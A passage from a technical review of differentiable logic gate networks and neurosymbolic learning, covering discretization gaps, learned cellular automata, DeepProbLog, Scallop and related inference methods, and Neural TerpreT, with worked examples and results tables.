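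Wang and colleagues found a way to learn the wiring without extra weights. Each of a node's 16 scores now belongs to a candidate, which is a gate with its own pair of inputs. Once one candidate has nearly all the weight, the software replaces the other 15 with new random ones. If no candidate stands out, it replaces all 16. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 2.73 percentage points in networks the same size as the 2022 ones. The table shows the main results, using each paper's own gate counts.

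| Network | MNIST | Gates | CIFAR-10 | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues, 2022 | 98.47% | 384,000 | 62.14% | 5.12 million |
| Petersen and colleagues, 2024, medium | 99.23% | 566,000 | 71.01% | 3.08 million |
| Petersen and colleagues, 2024, largest | 99.35% | 1.27 million | 86.29% | 61 million |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 99.38% | 520,000 | 72.56% | 2.33 million |

The 86.29% is still the highest CIFAR-10 figure of the four, but the first stage of that network consists of edge and curve detectors that were designed by hand rather than learned. Wang and colleagues leave the larger 2024 models out of their comparison because they regard this stage as ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The 2024 paper converts the stage to gates and includes those gates in its count. The best result without such detectors is 72.56%.

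The gate counts are also hard to compare. The original paper gives 1.27 million gates for the large 2024 MNIST design, but Wang and colleagues measured 6.2 million operations in it, even after pruning. They count only 251,000 in their own MNIST network after pruning.

These circuits are attractive mainly because they are fast. Wang and colleagues' MNIST circuit classifies a digit in 6.48 nanoseconds on a reprogrammable chip. Fieldhouse and Tang (2026), in *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, laid out a learned circuit as a custom chip in simulation, where it could classify 41.8 million digits per second with about 97% accuracy. Gates differ in size, with an XOR gate taking up twice the area of a NAND gate, so they also added the expected chip area to the loss. This reduced the area of an MNIST circuit by 35% and its accuracy from 98.04% to 97.66%.

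### When the largest weight picks the wrong gate

The discretization gap is the accuracy a network loses when each node keeps only the gate with the largest weight. For the 2022 networks it was below 0.1 percentage points on MNIST, but it is larger on harder tasks. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, report a drop of about 3% and found that the gap grew with depth. In a 12-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, 49.81% of the nodes still spread their weight across the gates about as widely as untrained nodes.

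*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a single node can go wrong, using the example of a node with weight 0.4 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.3 on OR.

| Inputs | A (0.4) | B (0.3) | OR (0.3) | Node's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outputs are closest to 0, 1, 1, 1, which is OR. But A has the largest weight, so discretization selects A, and the node's output for (0, 1) drops from 0.6 to 0. The 16 gates overlap. A and B each match OR on three of the four input pairs, so weight on either one also moves the node towards OR.

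Rüttgers and colleagues remove the overlap by giving each node four adjustable values, one for each input pair, instead of 16 scores. The node's output is

(1 − a)(1 − b)·w₀₀ + (1 − a)b·w₀₁ + a(1 − b)·w₁₀ + ab·w₁₁,

where w₀₁, for example, is the output for the inputs 0 and 1. Discretization rounds each value to 0 or 1. In the example, the four values are 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, and rounding them gives OR.

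The new form also helps training. In the old form, with its 16 scores, every gate has an opposite, such as A and NOT A, and their effects on the gradient cancel when their weights are similar. With the new form, a network 20 times as deep as the standard design reached the old form's best accuracy after 26,000 training steps instead of 222,000. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a convolutional network five times as deep as usual was more than 1.3 times as accurate with the new form, mainly because it lost less accuracy in discretization. Both forms started with most nodes copying an input. Without that start, the gradient almost vanished over 40 layers even with the new form.

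Yousefi and colleagues kept the 16 scores but trained with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, so the network runs definite gates during training. This reduced the discretization gap by 98% and left no undecided nodes. The network reached the original's best accuracy 4.5 times faster. The Gumbel noise helped even on its own, and adding the straight-through step reduced the gap further but slowed training slightly.

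Another remedy is to discretize part of the network during training. Wang and colleagues fix the gates of the first layer once it has settled, then those of the next, so that the later layers can adapt to binary inputs. On CIFAR-10 this gave higher accuracy than Gumbel noise. Once four layers were fixed, training was also 1.8 times faster than in the fully relaxed network, because fixed gates take less computation.

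### Three gaps instead of one

Even when every node puts almost all its weight on one gate, discretizing the network can produce a bad circuit. Gerlach (2026) proves this in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* with the following construction. Suppose 100 nodes each choose between the constants 0 and 1, the network outputs the number of 1s, and the correct output is 10. If every node has weight 0.1 on the constant 1, the relaxed network outputs 100 × 0.1 = 10. But every node has weight 0.9 on the constant 0, so discretization picks 0 for every node and the circuit outputs 0. The same happens with 1,000 nodes that each have weight 0.99 on the constant 0.

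Gerlach separates three differences in loss:

- The training gap is the loss of the trained relaxed network minus that of the best relaxed network.
- The relaxation gap is the loss of the best relaxed network minus that of the best definite circuit. It is never positive, because the relaxed networks include every definite circuit.
- The discretization gap is the loss of the discretized circuit minus that of the trained relaxed network.

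Their sum is how much worse the discretized circuit is than the best possible one. In the counting example with squared error, the first two gaps are zero and the discretization gap is 100.

A network can have a discretization gap even when no better circuit exists. Suppose a single gate has to predict a label that is 1 in a random 60% of cases. The best relaxed gate outputs 0.6, with an average squared error of 0.24. The best definite gate always outputs 1, with an error of 0.40. Discretization raises the loss by 0.16, but the relaxation gap is −0.16, so the two gaps sum to zero and no definite gate would do better. Conversely, a badly trained network can have no discretization gap and still produce a poor circuit.

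According to Gerlach, a 2026 paper by Kim further splits the discretization gap into the effect of replacing mixtures with single gates and the effect of then running those gates on bits instead of fractions. The second effect is zero if the inputs are already bits.

Since weights can be misleading, Gerlach tried selecting gates by their effect on the loss. Testing every gate in every node would take too many runs, so the method estimates each effect by multiplying the slope of the loss with respect to the node's output by how much the gate would change that output. Selecting the gate with the best estimate was unreliable and could substantially increase the loss. These estimates are accurate only for small changes in output, but the median squared change for the selected gates was 0.42, compared with 0.0000029 for the gates with the largest weights.

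The estimates were more useful for deciding when to fix a node at its largest-weight gate during training. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, fixing nodes this way scored 66.25%, compared with 64.63% for discretizing at the end of training. However, fixing all the nodes at once, two thirds of the way through, scored 66.41%. Gerlach concludes that adapting to definite gates during training is an important source of the gain, and that careful scheduling doesn't consistently help.

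### Circuits that run again and again

An image classifier runs its circuit once, while many programs repeat the same steps. In a cellular automaton, every cell in a grid repeatedly updates its state by the same rule, based on its own state and its neighbours'. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) used a differentiable logic gate network as the rule.

They first trained it on the Game of Life, an automaton in which each cell is alive or dead. A cell and its eight neighbours have 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and the training data gave the cell's correct next state for each one. The learned circuit was right on all 512. Of its 3,199 gates, 336 did something other than copy an input.

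The training data for the Game of Life labels every step, but a second experiment used only the final result. Each cell of a 16 × 16 grid started with random bits, the circuit ran for 20 steps, and the loss compared the last grid with a checkerboard. The learned rule produced the checkerboard and needed only five gates after pruning. It also produced a checkerboard on a grid four times as large when run for four times as many steps, and it repaired the pattern after the researchers temporarily disabled some cells.

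This is weak supervision over 20 steps, and the learned rule generalises to larger grids. But the task is narrow, because the correct output is the same checkerboard for every starting grid. A rule that draws the outline of a lizard needed 577 active gates. Miotti and colleagues report that training was numerically unstable and needed a lot of tuning, which makes larger tasks difficult.

### Why large circuits train when a small adder did not

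Using standard gradient descent, Gaunt and colleagues never found the five-gate full adder among about 10¹³ possible circuits. Yousefi and colleagues count about 10⁴⁶²³⁸² possible circuits for the 2022 MNIST network, which trains routinely, so the number of possible circuits can't explain the difference in training success.

Part of the explanation is that the tasks have different standards of success. An adder has to be right on all eight inputs, whereas a classifier that gets 62% of photographs right is publishable. Logic gate networks can also miss small exact rules. On MONK-2, a classic test with 17 input bits, a 72-gate network averaged 90.9% accuracy, while an ordinary neural network reached 100%. But gradient descent can sometimes find an exactly correct circuit, as it did for the Game of Life.

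Spare gates probably help too. Gaunt and colleagues succeeded more often on the adder when they added gates, and the automata had far more gates than they needed. The update network for the checkerboard started with 2,816 gates, and five were enough in the end. Miotti and colleagues didn't try to train a five-gate network directly, so their result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

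The adder search also had to find the connections, while the original logic gate networks learn only the gates. But learning connections is not an obstacle in itself, at least in a large network with many candidates, since Wang and colleagues got better results when they learned the connections as well.

Another possible explanation is that classifiers offer more partial credit. Hundreds or thousands of output nodes contribute to the choice of class, so a slight improvement in one node can lower the loss regardless of the others. In a small adder, an intermediate gate may be useless until the gates after it are right. This is conjecture, since neither Gaunt and colleagues nor Petersen and colleagues compared the two situations. One could test it directly by training a full adder inside a wide network, with fixed and with learned wiring, and varying the number of spare gates.

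### What the circuits lack as programs

A learned circuit is a definite program in that it runs without any blending, but it lacks much of what makes source code useful. It has no variables that can hold a number and change as the program runs, only wires that each carry one bit to a fixed place. It also has a fixed number of inputs, so a circuit trained on 784 pixels can't take a larger image, and it has no loop to work through a list of unknown length.

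Running a circuit repeatedly removes some of these limits. The cells of an automaton store bits from one step to the next, and the same rule works on a grid of any size. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* applies a similar idea to sequences. But in both cases the designer supplies the repetition, as the programmer supplied the loop in the Forth sorting sketch, and training determines only the step that is repeated.

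Most of these circuits are too large for a person to understand. A person can follow the five gates of the checkerboard rule, but not the 251,000 operations of an MNIST classifier, where nothing marks which gates respond to a loop or a stroke. The classifier also only picks one of ten classes. Adding two handwritten digits would require either a separate program that treats those classes as numbers and adds them, or training that also finds a circuit for addition.

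## Training a perception network through a known program

In the grid task of Gaunt and colleagues, a learner has to work out which digits to add while learning to read handwriting. In a simpler task, the program is given and the learner only has to learn to read. A network receives images of two handwritten digits, a fixed program adds the digits the network predicts, and the only training label is the sum.

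### How a sum labels its digits

Let p₁(a) be the probability that the network gives to digit a in the first image, and p₂(b) the probability it gives to digit b in the second. The program outputs s for every pair of readings that adds up to s, so the probability of s is

P(s) = Σ_a p₁(a) · p₂(s − a),

and the loss is −ln P(s). A softmax turns the network's ten scores for an image into its ten probabilities. Raising the first image's score for digit a changes P(s) at the rate p₁(a) · [p₂(s − a) − P(s)]. Dividing by P(s) gives the slope of ln P(s), which is the push on that score:

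push = p₁(a) · p₂(s − a) / P(s) − p₁(a).

The fraction is the posterior probability that the first digit is *a*, given that the sum is *s*. The push is therefore the posterior minus the network's current probability. Training with ordinary digit labels gives the same formula, but with the posterior replaced by 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. The sum provides a soft label that depends partly on the network's current probabilities.

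Suppose each image shows a 0 or a 1, and the observed sum is 1. The network gives 0 a probability of 0.6 in the first image and 0.2 in the second. The readings 0 + 1 have probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the readings 1 + 0 have probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so a sum of 1 has probability 0.56. The posterior probability that the first bit is 0 is 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.857, and the push on its score is 0.857 − 0.6 = +0.257. In the second image, the push on the score for 1 is smaller, 0.857 − 0.8 = +0.057, because the network already gave that reading a probability of 0.8.

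With ten digits, some sums are far more informative than others. The table shows how different sums push an untrained network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1.

| Observed sum | Possible first digits | Posterior of each | Push on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.9 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0 to 4 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 9 | 0 to 9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 18 | 9 | 1 | +0.9 |

A sum of 0 or 18 has the same effect as labelling both digits directly, while a sum of 9 gives an untrained network no information about either digit. Only 2% of random pairs have a sum of 0 or 18, but that is about 600 pairs out of 30,000. Once the network can recognise a 0, a sum of 5 for a pair containing a 0 labels the other image as a 5. Each digit the network learns makes more sums informative.

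Training can get stuck early. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) notes that this happens in about one in five runs of Logic Tensor Networks, an earlier system. The paper's own network, trained only on sums, learned to read about 97% of digits correctly. Sums of two digits are enough to identify every digit, but with some other programs, several different ways of reading the inputs fit all the answers.

The same gradient rule holds for any fixed program. Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) prove in *EM-NeSy* that the gradient from the final answer equals the gradient of an ordinary cross-entropy loss with the posterior as its label. The network can therefore train on a posterior computed by any method, without passing gradients back through the program. In a test on adding two 100-digit numbers, this cut training time from 36 minutes to 9 and peak memory from 91 gigabytes to 36. Accuracy was low either way,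 at 9% and 12%, and the difference was within the variation between runs.

Seibt and colleagues also tried keeping only the most probable readings and treating them as certain. Accuracy on four-digit numbers fell from 92.5% to 33.4%. In the bit example, this would turn the posterior of 0.857 into 1, and a network that started with wrong predictions would train on them.

### DeepProbLog and Scallop

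Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built this calculation into a general programming language. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which each fact can have a probability. In DeepProbLog, a neural network can supply those probabilities. The whole addition program is one rule:

addition(X, Y, Z) ← digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z = A + B

X and Y are images, and the network gives a probability to each fact of the form "image X shows the digit A".

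The calculation is harder when several facts can lead to the same answer at once. In one of the paper's examples, a player tosses two coins and draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, and wins by drawing red or getting at least one head. The network has to learn to distinguish heads from tails using only wins and losses as labels. Suppose it gives heads a probability of 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and the chance of red is 0.5. Because the ways of winning overlap, adding the three numbers counts some outcomes more than once and gives 1.6, which can't be a probability.

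DeepProbLog first collects the rules and facts that bear on the question and rewrites them as a logical formula. It then compiles the formula into a diagram whose alternatives never overlap. In the game, they could be:

- The first coin is heads, with probability 0.9.
- The first coin is tails and the second is heads, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.
- Both coins are tails and the ball is red, with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04.

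The total is 0.96. DeepProbLog computes the slopes along with the probabilities, using the rules for differentiating sums and products. The chance of winning has a slope of 0.4 with respect to the first coin's probability of heads, and 0.05 with respect to the second's. The second coin matters less because the first is probably heads.

On single-digit addition, DeepProbLog learned faster and scored higher than a convolutional network that mapped both images directly to one of the 19 possible sums. The follow-up, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), explains that the ordinary network has to handle 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to recognise ten. After training on single digits, DeepProbLog could also add three-digit numbers, because the program already contained the rule for combining digits.

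Manhaeve and colleagues then repeated the Forth sorting experiment. DeepProbLog still sorted 64 digits perfectly when trained on sequences of up to six digits, whereas the Forth version already did much worse when trained on sequences of four.

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) makes the exactness of the calculation adjustable. It records how the program derived each conclusion. A proof is a set of facts that is enough to derive the answer, so a sum of 9 has ten proofs, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. Scallop can compute the probability from only the k most probable proofs, and the usual recommendation is k = 3. In the bit example, k = 1 would keep 0 + 1 and drop 1 + 0, so the push on the first bit would rise from 0.257 to 0.4.

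Scallop's introductory example is a maze game on a 5 × 5 grid. A network classifies each cell of the picture as the player, the goal, an enemy or empty, and a short program looks for a safe path. The only feedback is whether the player reached the goal. After training on 50 games, the system won 99.4% of its test games. A standard reinforcement learning network won 84.9% after 50,000 games, but it also had to learn to plan a path, while Scallop used a planning program that the programmer had already written.

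### When an exact answer is cheap

According to *A-NeSI* (2022), DeepProbLog's inference time grows about a hundredfold each time both numbers get one digit longer. The number of possible readings grows at the same rate, because each extra pair of images can be read in 10 × 10 = 100 ways.

Listing every reading is often unnecessary. If the program adds 15 single digits, there are 10¹⁵ possible combinations of readings, and checking a billion per second would take more than 11 days for a single training example. The software can instead keep a probability distribution over the running total. After k digits, the total has 9k + 1 possible values, so including the next digit takes 10 × (9k + 1) multiplications. For 15 digits, this method gives exactly the same answer with 9,590 multiplications.

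The saving is possible when the program can discard the earlier digits and keep only a small summary of them. The table lists some examples.

| Program | What it has to remember | Number of possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Total of single digits | Running total | 9k + 1 after k digits |
| Largest digit | Largest so far | 10 |
| Whether the total is odd | Odd or even so far | 2 |
| Sum of two long numbers, column by column | Carry | 2 |
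| Whether a 9 × 9 Sudoku grid is valid, row by row | Digits already used in each column | Up to 126⁹ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ after four rows |

Each image must also enter the calculation only once, or multiplying marginals gives the wrong result, as it did in the XOR example. This works for a running total because the total and the next digit come from different images. A program that used the same digit again later would have to store that digit as well as the total.

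To add two long numbers, the program works column by column. Each column has two digits and a carry, which gives 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, so two 100-digit numbers need about 20,000 steps instead of 10²⁰⁰. *DeepProofLog* (2025) uses this method. *Π-NeSy* (2025) points out that other systems, including Logic Tensor Networks, represent every possible sum explicitly, so the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of digits.

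Learning from the sum of two long numbers is also easier than learning from the total of many single digits. The sum of two 100-digit numbers has at least 100 digits, each of which gives some information about one column, whereas the total of 200 single digits is one number between 0 and 1,800.

### Approximations as the inputs grow

A person usually has to find a suitable summary, and some programs don't have a small one, so researchers have developed several approximations. A-NeSI trains a second network to predict the distribution of the program's answer from the distributions of the digits. This network replaces the exact calculation, and its running time grows slightly more slowly than the number of digits.

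ISED, the method in *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (2024), works with any program it can run, including one that calls an outside service. It samples readings from the network's probabilities, runs the program on each sample and records rules such as "if the digits are 1 and 2, the sum is 3". It calculates the probability of the right answer from these rules alone. ISED gives a stronger training signal than REINFORCE when there are many inputs. IndeCateR is a lower-variance version of REINFORCE.

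*CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025) requires the user to divide the program into small parts, such as sums of two numbers. It then tabulates each part's outputs and compresses the table. The table for a + b compresses very well because each entry is a row number plus a column number. For the last step in adding 1,024 digits, the full table has about 21 million entries, while the compressed version needs fewer than 20,000 numbers. However, each step calculates only an expected value, which CTSketch turns back into a distribution centred on that value.

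Choi and colleagues compared these methods and DeepSoftLog, another probabilistic logic system, on totals of 4 to 1,024 digits, using 5,000 training examples and a limit of five seconds per example. The table shows the percentage of test totals that were exactly right. The last row shows what a network that reads 99% of digits correctly would score if every digit had to be right.

| Method | 4 digits | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
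|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scallop | 88.9 | 8.4 | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| DeepSoftLog | 94.1 | 2.2 | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| A-NeSI | 93.5 | 17.1 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| ISED | 90.8 | 73.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | Error |
| IndeCateR | 92.6 | 83.0 | 44.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| CTSketch | 92.2 | 83.8 | 47.1 | 7.8 | 2.7 |
| 99% reader | 96.1 | 85.2 | 52.6 | 7.6 | 0.003 |

With four digits, all the methods do well. With 16, keeping a few proofs no longer works. A total of 72 has more than 10¹⁴ proofs, and an untrained network gives them nearly equal probabilities, so the few that Scallop keeps are close to arbitrary. Sampling works with more digits but needs many samples. IndeCateR used 25,600 samples per example and still failed at 256 digits.

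At 1,024 digits, the accuracy of the total is a poor measure of how well a network reads digits, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out and always guessing the most common total would be right about 0.4% of the time. Accuracy on individual digits is more informative. CTSketch's network read 93.7% of them correctly, while A-NeSI's read only 17.9%.

Exact calculation is possible at this size, despite the timeouts. A running total over 1,024 digits takes about 47 million multiplications per example, which a graphics processor can do quickly. CTSketch relies on the user to break the total into smaller sums, so part of its advantage comes from the user's knowledge of the program.

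Exact methods do better when the task is to add two long numbers. For 15-digit numbers, DeepSoftLog got 77.1% of the sums right, A-NeSI 76.8% and CTSketch 74.8%. They differed much more in speed. One pass through the training data took CTSketch 1.7 seconds, A-NeSI 53 seconds and DeepSoftLog more than 20 minutes.

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) saves time by ruling out many readings at once. Suppose the observed sum ends in 5. If the two numbers end in 3 and 4, their sum ends in 7, so DPNL discards that pair without considering any other image. Only ten of the 100 possible pairs survive in each column. However, DPNL explores every surviving branch separately, even when two branches have reached the same carry, so its running time still grows exponentially. A faster version stops at a time limit and reports guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the true probability.

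The next table gives accuracy on sums of two numbers, with the average reasoning time per training example in brackets. For A-NeSI, it shows the variant that did best on four-digit numbers.

| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 91.0% (0.03 s) | 87.4% (0.48 s) | 83.2% (6.13 s) | Timeout |
| DPNL, time limit | 91.2% (0.006 s) | 86.4% (0.03 s) | 82.7% (0.27 s) | 72.3% (1.94 s) |
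| DeepProbLog | 91.0% (0.48 s) | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| Scallop, top k | 82.6% (0.02 s) | 75.2% (0.95 s) | Timeout | Timeout |
| A-NeSI | 89.5% (0.02 s) | 77.1% (0.02 s) | 65.8% (0.03 s) | 70.2% (0.03 s) |

These accuracies come from short training runs. With more training, A-NeSI has reached 92.6% on four-digit numbers, so the table mainly shows that methods with better inference need less data. A-NeSI scores higher on eight-digit numbers than on four-digit ones because all the methods trained for longer on eight digits. DPNL's accuracy on eight-digit numbers had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across runs.

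Sudoku is a harder test because its rules connect the cells in many overlapping ways. The network receives a grid of digit images, and the only label is whether the grid is valid. On 4 × 4 grids, exact DPNL classified 91.2% correctly. On 9 × 9 grids, exact inference ran out of time. The time-limited version reached 75.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, it started with a network that could already read digits.

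Sampling has trouble with Sudoku because a randomly filled grid is almost never valid. Seibt and colleagues therefore weighted each sample by the share of the rules it satisfied, so that nearly correct samples also counted. They got 86.3% accuracy on 4 × 4 grids after 1.4 minutes of training, but only 53.3% on 9 × 9 grids. The method did better at learning the cost of each kind of terrain from maps labelled only with the shortest path. On 12 × 12 maps, it matched A-NeSI's accuracy of 99% in 7 minutes, while A-NeSI took 439. On 30 × 30 maps, its accuracy averaged 70% and varied greatly between runs.

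Even a well-trained network can produce readings that break the rules. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) adds a layer that adjusts a network's probabilities so that its top choices always satisfy the rules. On 30 × 30 maps, all of CASPER's paths were valid, compared with less than 7% for approximate methods. Valid answers can still be wrong, however, and CASPER solved 66% of Sudoku boards correctly.

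### Photographs and video

Most of these experiments use handwritten digits, which are easy to recognise. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) extends the addition task to more realistic images without changing the program. It uses photographs of house numbers and images from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes stand in for the digits. Its perception network is ResNet50, which is much larger than the networks usually used to recognise digits.

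Identifying plants from photographs of their leaves is a more natural use of a program. In the version Valentin and colleagues tested, a network estimates a leaf's edge, shape and texture, and a fixed decision tree uses these to pick one of 11 species. The 330 training photographs are labeled with the species but not the three features. DPNL identified 80.8% of the test leaves correctly, and plain REINFORCE identified 79.6%. This difference is within the variation between runs, so exact inference had no clear advantage on this task, which has only 120 possible combinations of features.

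Choi and colleagues used a language model as part of the program. The object detector YOLOv8 and a small network identify the objects in a photograph, and GPT-4 uses the list of objects to decide what kind of room or scene the photograph shows. No gradient can pass through GPT-4, but CTSketch needs only a table of GPT-4's answers. In another test, with handwritten formulas of up to seven symbols, the table had 14⁷ ≈ 105 million entries before compression, and the system reached 95% accuracy after 70 minutes.

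The most realistic experiments use video. *LASER* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to produce scene graphs, which list the objects in each part of a video and the relations between them, such as "the sponge is on the table". The training label is a caption, which GPT-4 turns into a logical description of what should happen and in what order. Scallop then calculates the probability that the network's scene graphs satisfy this description, and that probability provides the training signal.

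One of the datasets had 126 object classes, 57 kinds of relation, and 1,538 captioned training clips. The network started from SigLIP, a model already trained to match images with text, and received boxes marking where the objects were. Training on captions raised its accuracy on the properties of single objects from 20.4% to 31.6%. Its accuracy on relations barely changed, from 69.4% to 70.1%.

The LASER network also learned 37 properties and relations from 10,000 videos in a second dataset, which shows people handling everyday objects. Its F1 score, a measure that combines missed and false detections, was 0.77 with expert-written descriptions of the actions and 0.73 with captions. An earlier method that also used expert descriptions scored 0.74. LASER was also trained using common-sense rules and rough information about when events happened. Without these two additions, its score fell from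 0.77 to 0.31. The number of object pairs grows quickly in crowded scenes, which limits LASER to short videos.

In *ESCA*, Huang, Keoliya and colleagues (2025) applied the LASER method to more than 87,000 videos to fine-tune CLIP, a model trained on images and text, into a scene-graph model called SGClip. GPT-4 wrote the captions and turned them into logical descriptions, while the pretrained models Grounding DINO and SAM2 located the objects. SGClip identified objects and relations better than CLIP on three datasets it had not trained on. After further training on about 800 labelled videos, it recognised actions in another dataset with 92.1% accuracy.

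These video systems need no human labels for the scene graphs, but their captions provide much more information than a sum does. A caption names many of the objects and relations that the network has to find, and the pretrained models can already recognise many of them. The digit experiments use simpler images, but they are a stricter test of learning from final answers alone, because the network starts without knowing any of the symbols.

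## Learning the program and the perception network together

In the digit-grid task, the learner has to work out both what the images show and which cells to add. A program that adds the wrong cells gives the network misleading labels, and until the network can recognize the digits, the right program predicts the sums little better than a wrong one. Gaunt and colleagues built Neural TerpreT to learn both at once. It extends TERPRET, their language for describing machines, with neural functions that a program can call like any other instruction.

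### A digit reader inside the interpreter

The neural function for digits is a small network that outputs a probability for each digit. The interpreter's registers hold numbers in the same form, so an instruction such as ADD can use the network's output directly. The gradient from the final sum reaches both the scores for the program's blanks and the network's weights.

On the two-by-two grids, a read head starts on the top-left cell. A program has up to four instructions, and each writes its result to a register of its own, which can hold any number from 0 to 18. The instructions are:

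- MOVE_NORTH, MOVE_EAST, MOVE_SOUTH and MOVE_WEST, which move the head one cell and return the network's reading of the new cell
- ADD, which adds the contents of two registers
- NOOP, which does nothing

Training has to determine every instruction, the registers it uses and the network that reads the images. The table shows a solution for the right-hand column, run on a grid with 3 and 8 in the top row and 1 and 5 in the bottom row.

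| Register | Instruction | Content |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Read the starting cell (fixed in advance) | 3 |
| R1 | MOVE_EAST | 8 |
| R2 | MOVE_SOUTH | 5 |
| R3 | ADD(R1, R2) | 13 |
| R4 | NOOP | – |

The program returns R3. Four more tasks use grids of handwritten operators (plus, minus, times and divide). The learner also receives three ordinary numbers, and the label is the result of combining them from left to right with the two operators in one row or column. For the numbers 4, 2 and 3 and the operators plus and times, the label is (4 + 2) × 3 = 18. An APPLY instruction, which takes two numbers and an operator, replaces ADD. This machine has up to about 10¹² possible programs.

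The operators need their own network, and training must also determine which network a program calls. Gaunt and colleagues allow at most one untrained network per new task. If a program could choose between two untrained networks, the interpreter would blend their outputs while the choice was undecided, and gradient descent would train both networks on the blended output. One network might learn to read some of the digits and the other the rest, so neither would be useful alone. The first task therefore has only the digit network, and the operator network becomes available afterwards.

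### Eight tasks in sequence

Gaunt and colleagues trained on a changing mixture of the eight tasks, in which each task dominated in turn. They deliberately kept the data scarce. When trained on an addition task alone with only 1,000 different grids, Neural TerpreT and the ordinary networks all reached only about 40% accuracy. With 4,000 or more grids, they all passed 80%. High accuracy in the scarce setting therefore had to come from sharing knowledge between tasks.

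The four comparison systems replaced the interpreter with more network layers. One trained a separate network for each task, one linked each new network to frozen earlier ones, and two shared their image readers across all tasks. The table gives the final accuracy of Neural TerpreT and of the best comparison system on each task.

| Task | Best neural baseline | Neural TerpreT |
|---|---|---|
| Add top row | 35% | 87% |
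| Add left column | 47% | 87% |
| Add bottom row | 56% | 86% |
| Add right column | 60% | 86% |
| Apply top row | 40% | 98% |
| Apply left column | 51% | 100% |
| Apply bottom row | 48% | 100% |
| Apply right column | 51% | 100% |

The addition scores are lower because digits are harder to read than the operators. The operator data contained only four symbols, all handwritten by one person. If the programs are right and reading errors are independent, 87% accuracy on sums corresponds to about 93% accuracy on single digits.

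Neural TerpreT's accuracy on the first task kept rising after its examples had stopped, because later addition tasks improved the shared digit network. The strongest shared baseline on the addition tasks lost accuracy on them whenever training moved to operators, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Gaunt and colleagues suspect that Neural TerpreT avoids this because a program that doesn't call the digit network sends no gradient to it. In both the baseline and their own system, they set the learning rate of the image readers 100 times lower than that of the task-specific parts, so the low rate alone doesn't explain the difference.

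### A loop for handwritten arithmetic

In the last task, the input is a strip of handwritten digits and operators of any length, and the label is the value of the expression. A correct program reads the next operator, reads the next digit, applies the operator to the running result and repeats until the strip ends. The machine for this task consists of blocks with jumps, and training has to find the loop. Training starts with the two image networks from the earlier tasks and uses only expressions with two digits.

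Only two of 100 random restarts found a correct program. The successful runs were easy to recognise because accuracy on held-out data rose suddenly, typically after about 30,000 training examples. The obstacle was jumps between instructions, as in the list programs of Feser and colleagues. The number of possible programs can't explain the low success rate, since this machine has about 10⁶, a million times fewer than the grid machine. Perception can't explain it either, because the networks could already recognise their inputs. A million programs is also few enough to test one by one, and later systems do search systematically for a program's structure, using gradient descent only for the neural parts.

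The loop works for expressions of any length, so the only errors on long expressions come from misread symbols. Digit accuracy levelled off at 97.5%, so the probability of reading all 16 digits of an expression correctly is 0.975¹⁶, or about 67%. For 100 digits, it is about 8%. An LSTM, a standard network for sequences, did worse on expressions of up to 16 digits, even though it had trained on examples with up to five digits.

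### Learning the addition table as well

Neural TerpreT had a built-in ADD instruction, which helped fix what each symbol meant. *Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2022) does without one. Its system receives images of two digits and their sum, as in the previous section, but must also learn addition, as a 10 × 10 table whose cells start blank. Each cell can hold any whole number from 0 to 18, so there are about 10¹²⁸ possible tables.

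The system makes definite choices instead of blending the possibilities. Suppose it reads two images as symbols 3 and 5, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and the table entry for that pair is 8, with confidence 0.7. It answers 8 with the lowest of the three confidences, 0.6. Training raises that confidence if the sum is 8 and lowers it otherwise, so only the least certain choice changes, whether it is a reading or a table entry. During training the system also occasionally picks a random symbol, so that it doesn't settle on its choices too early.

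The system got 98.8% of the sums right. DeepProbLog, which receives the rules of addition, scored 97.2% in the same comparison. In a harder version with two separate image networks and 20 available symbols instead of 10, the system scored 97.9% and learned to leave the spare symbols unused.

Training matches symbols to digits arbitrarily, so symbol 3 may stand for the digit 7. The rows and columns of the table are rearranged to match, so the sums come out the same. Daniele and colleagues used labelled digits after training to find the renaming that made the table readable. The digit network is useful even without that step. For subtraction, they swapped in a blank table and reached 98.1% accuracy after training on a single example of each pair of digits.

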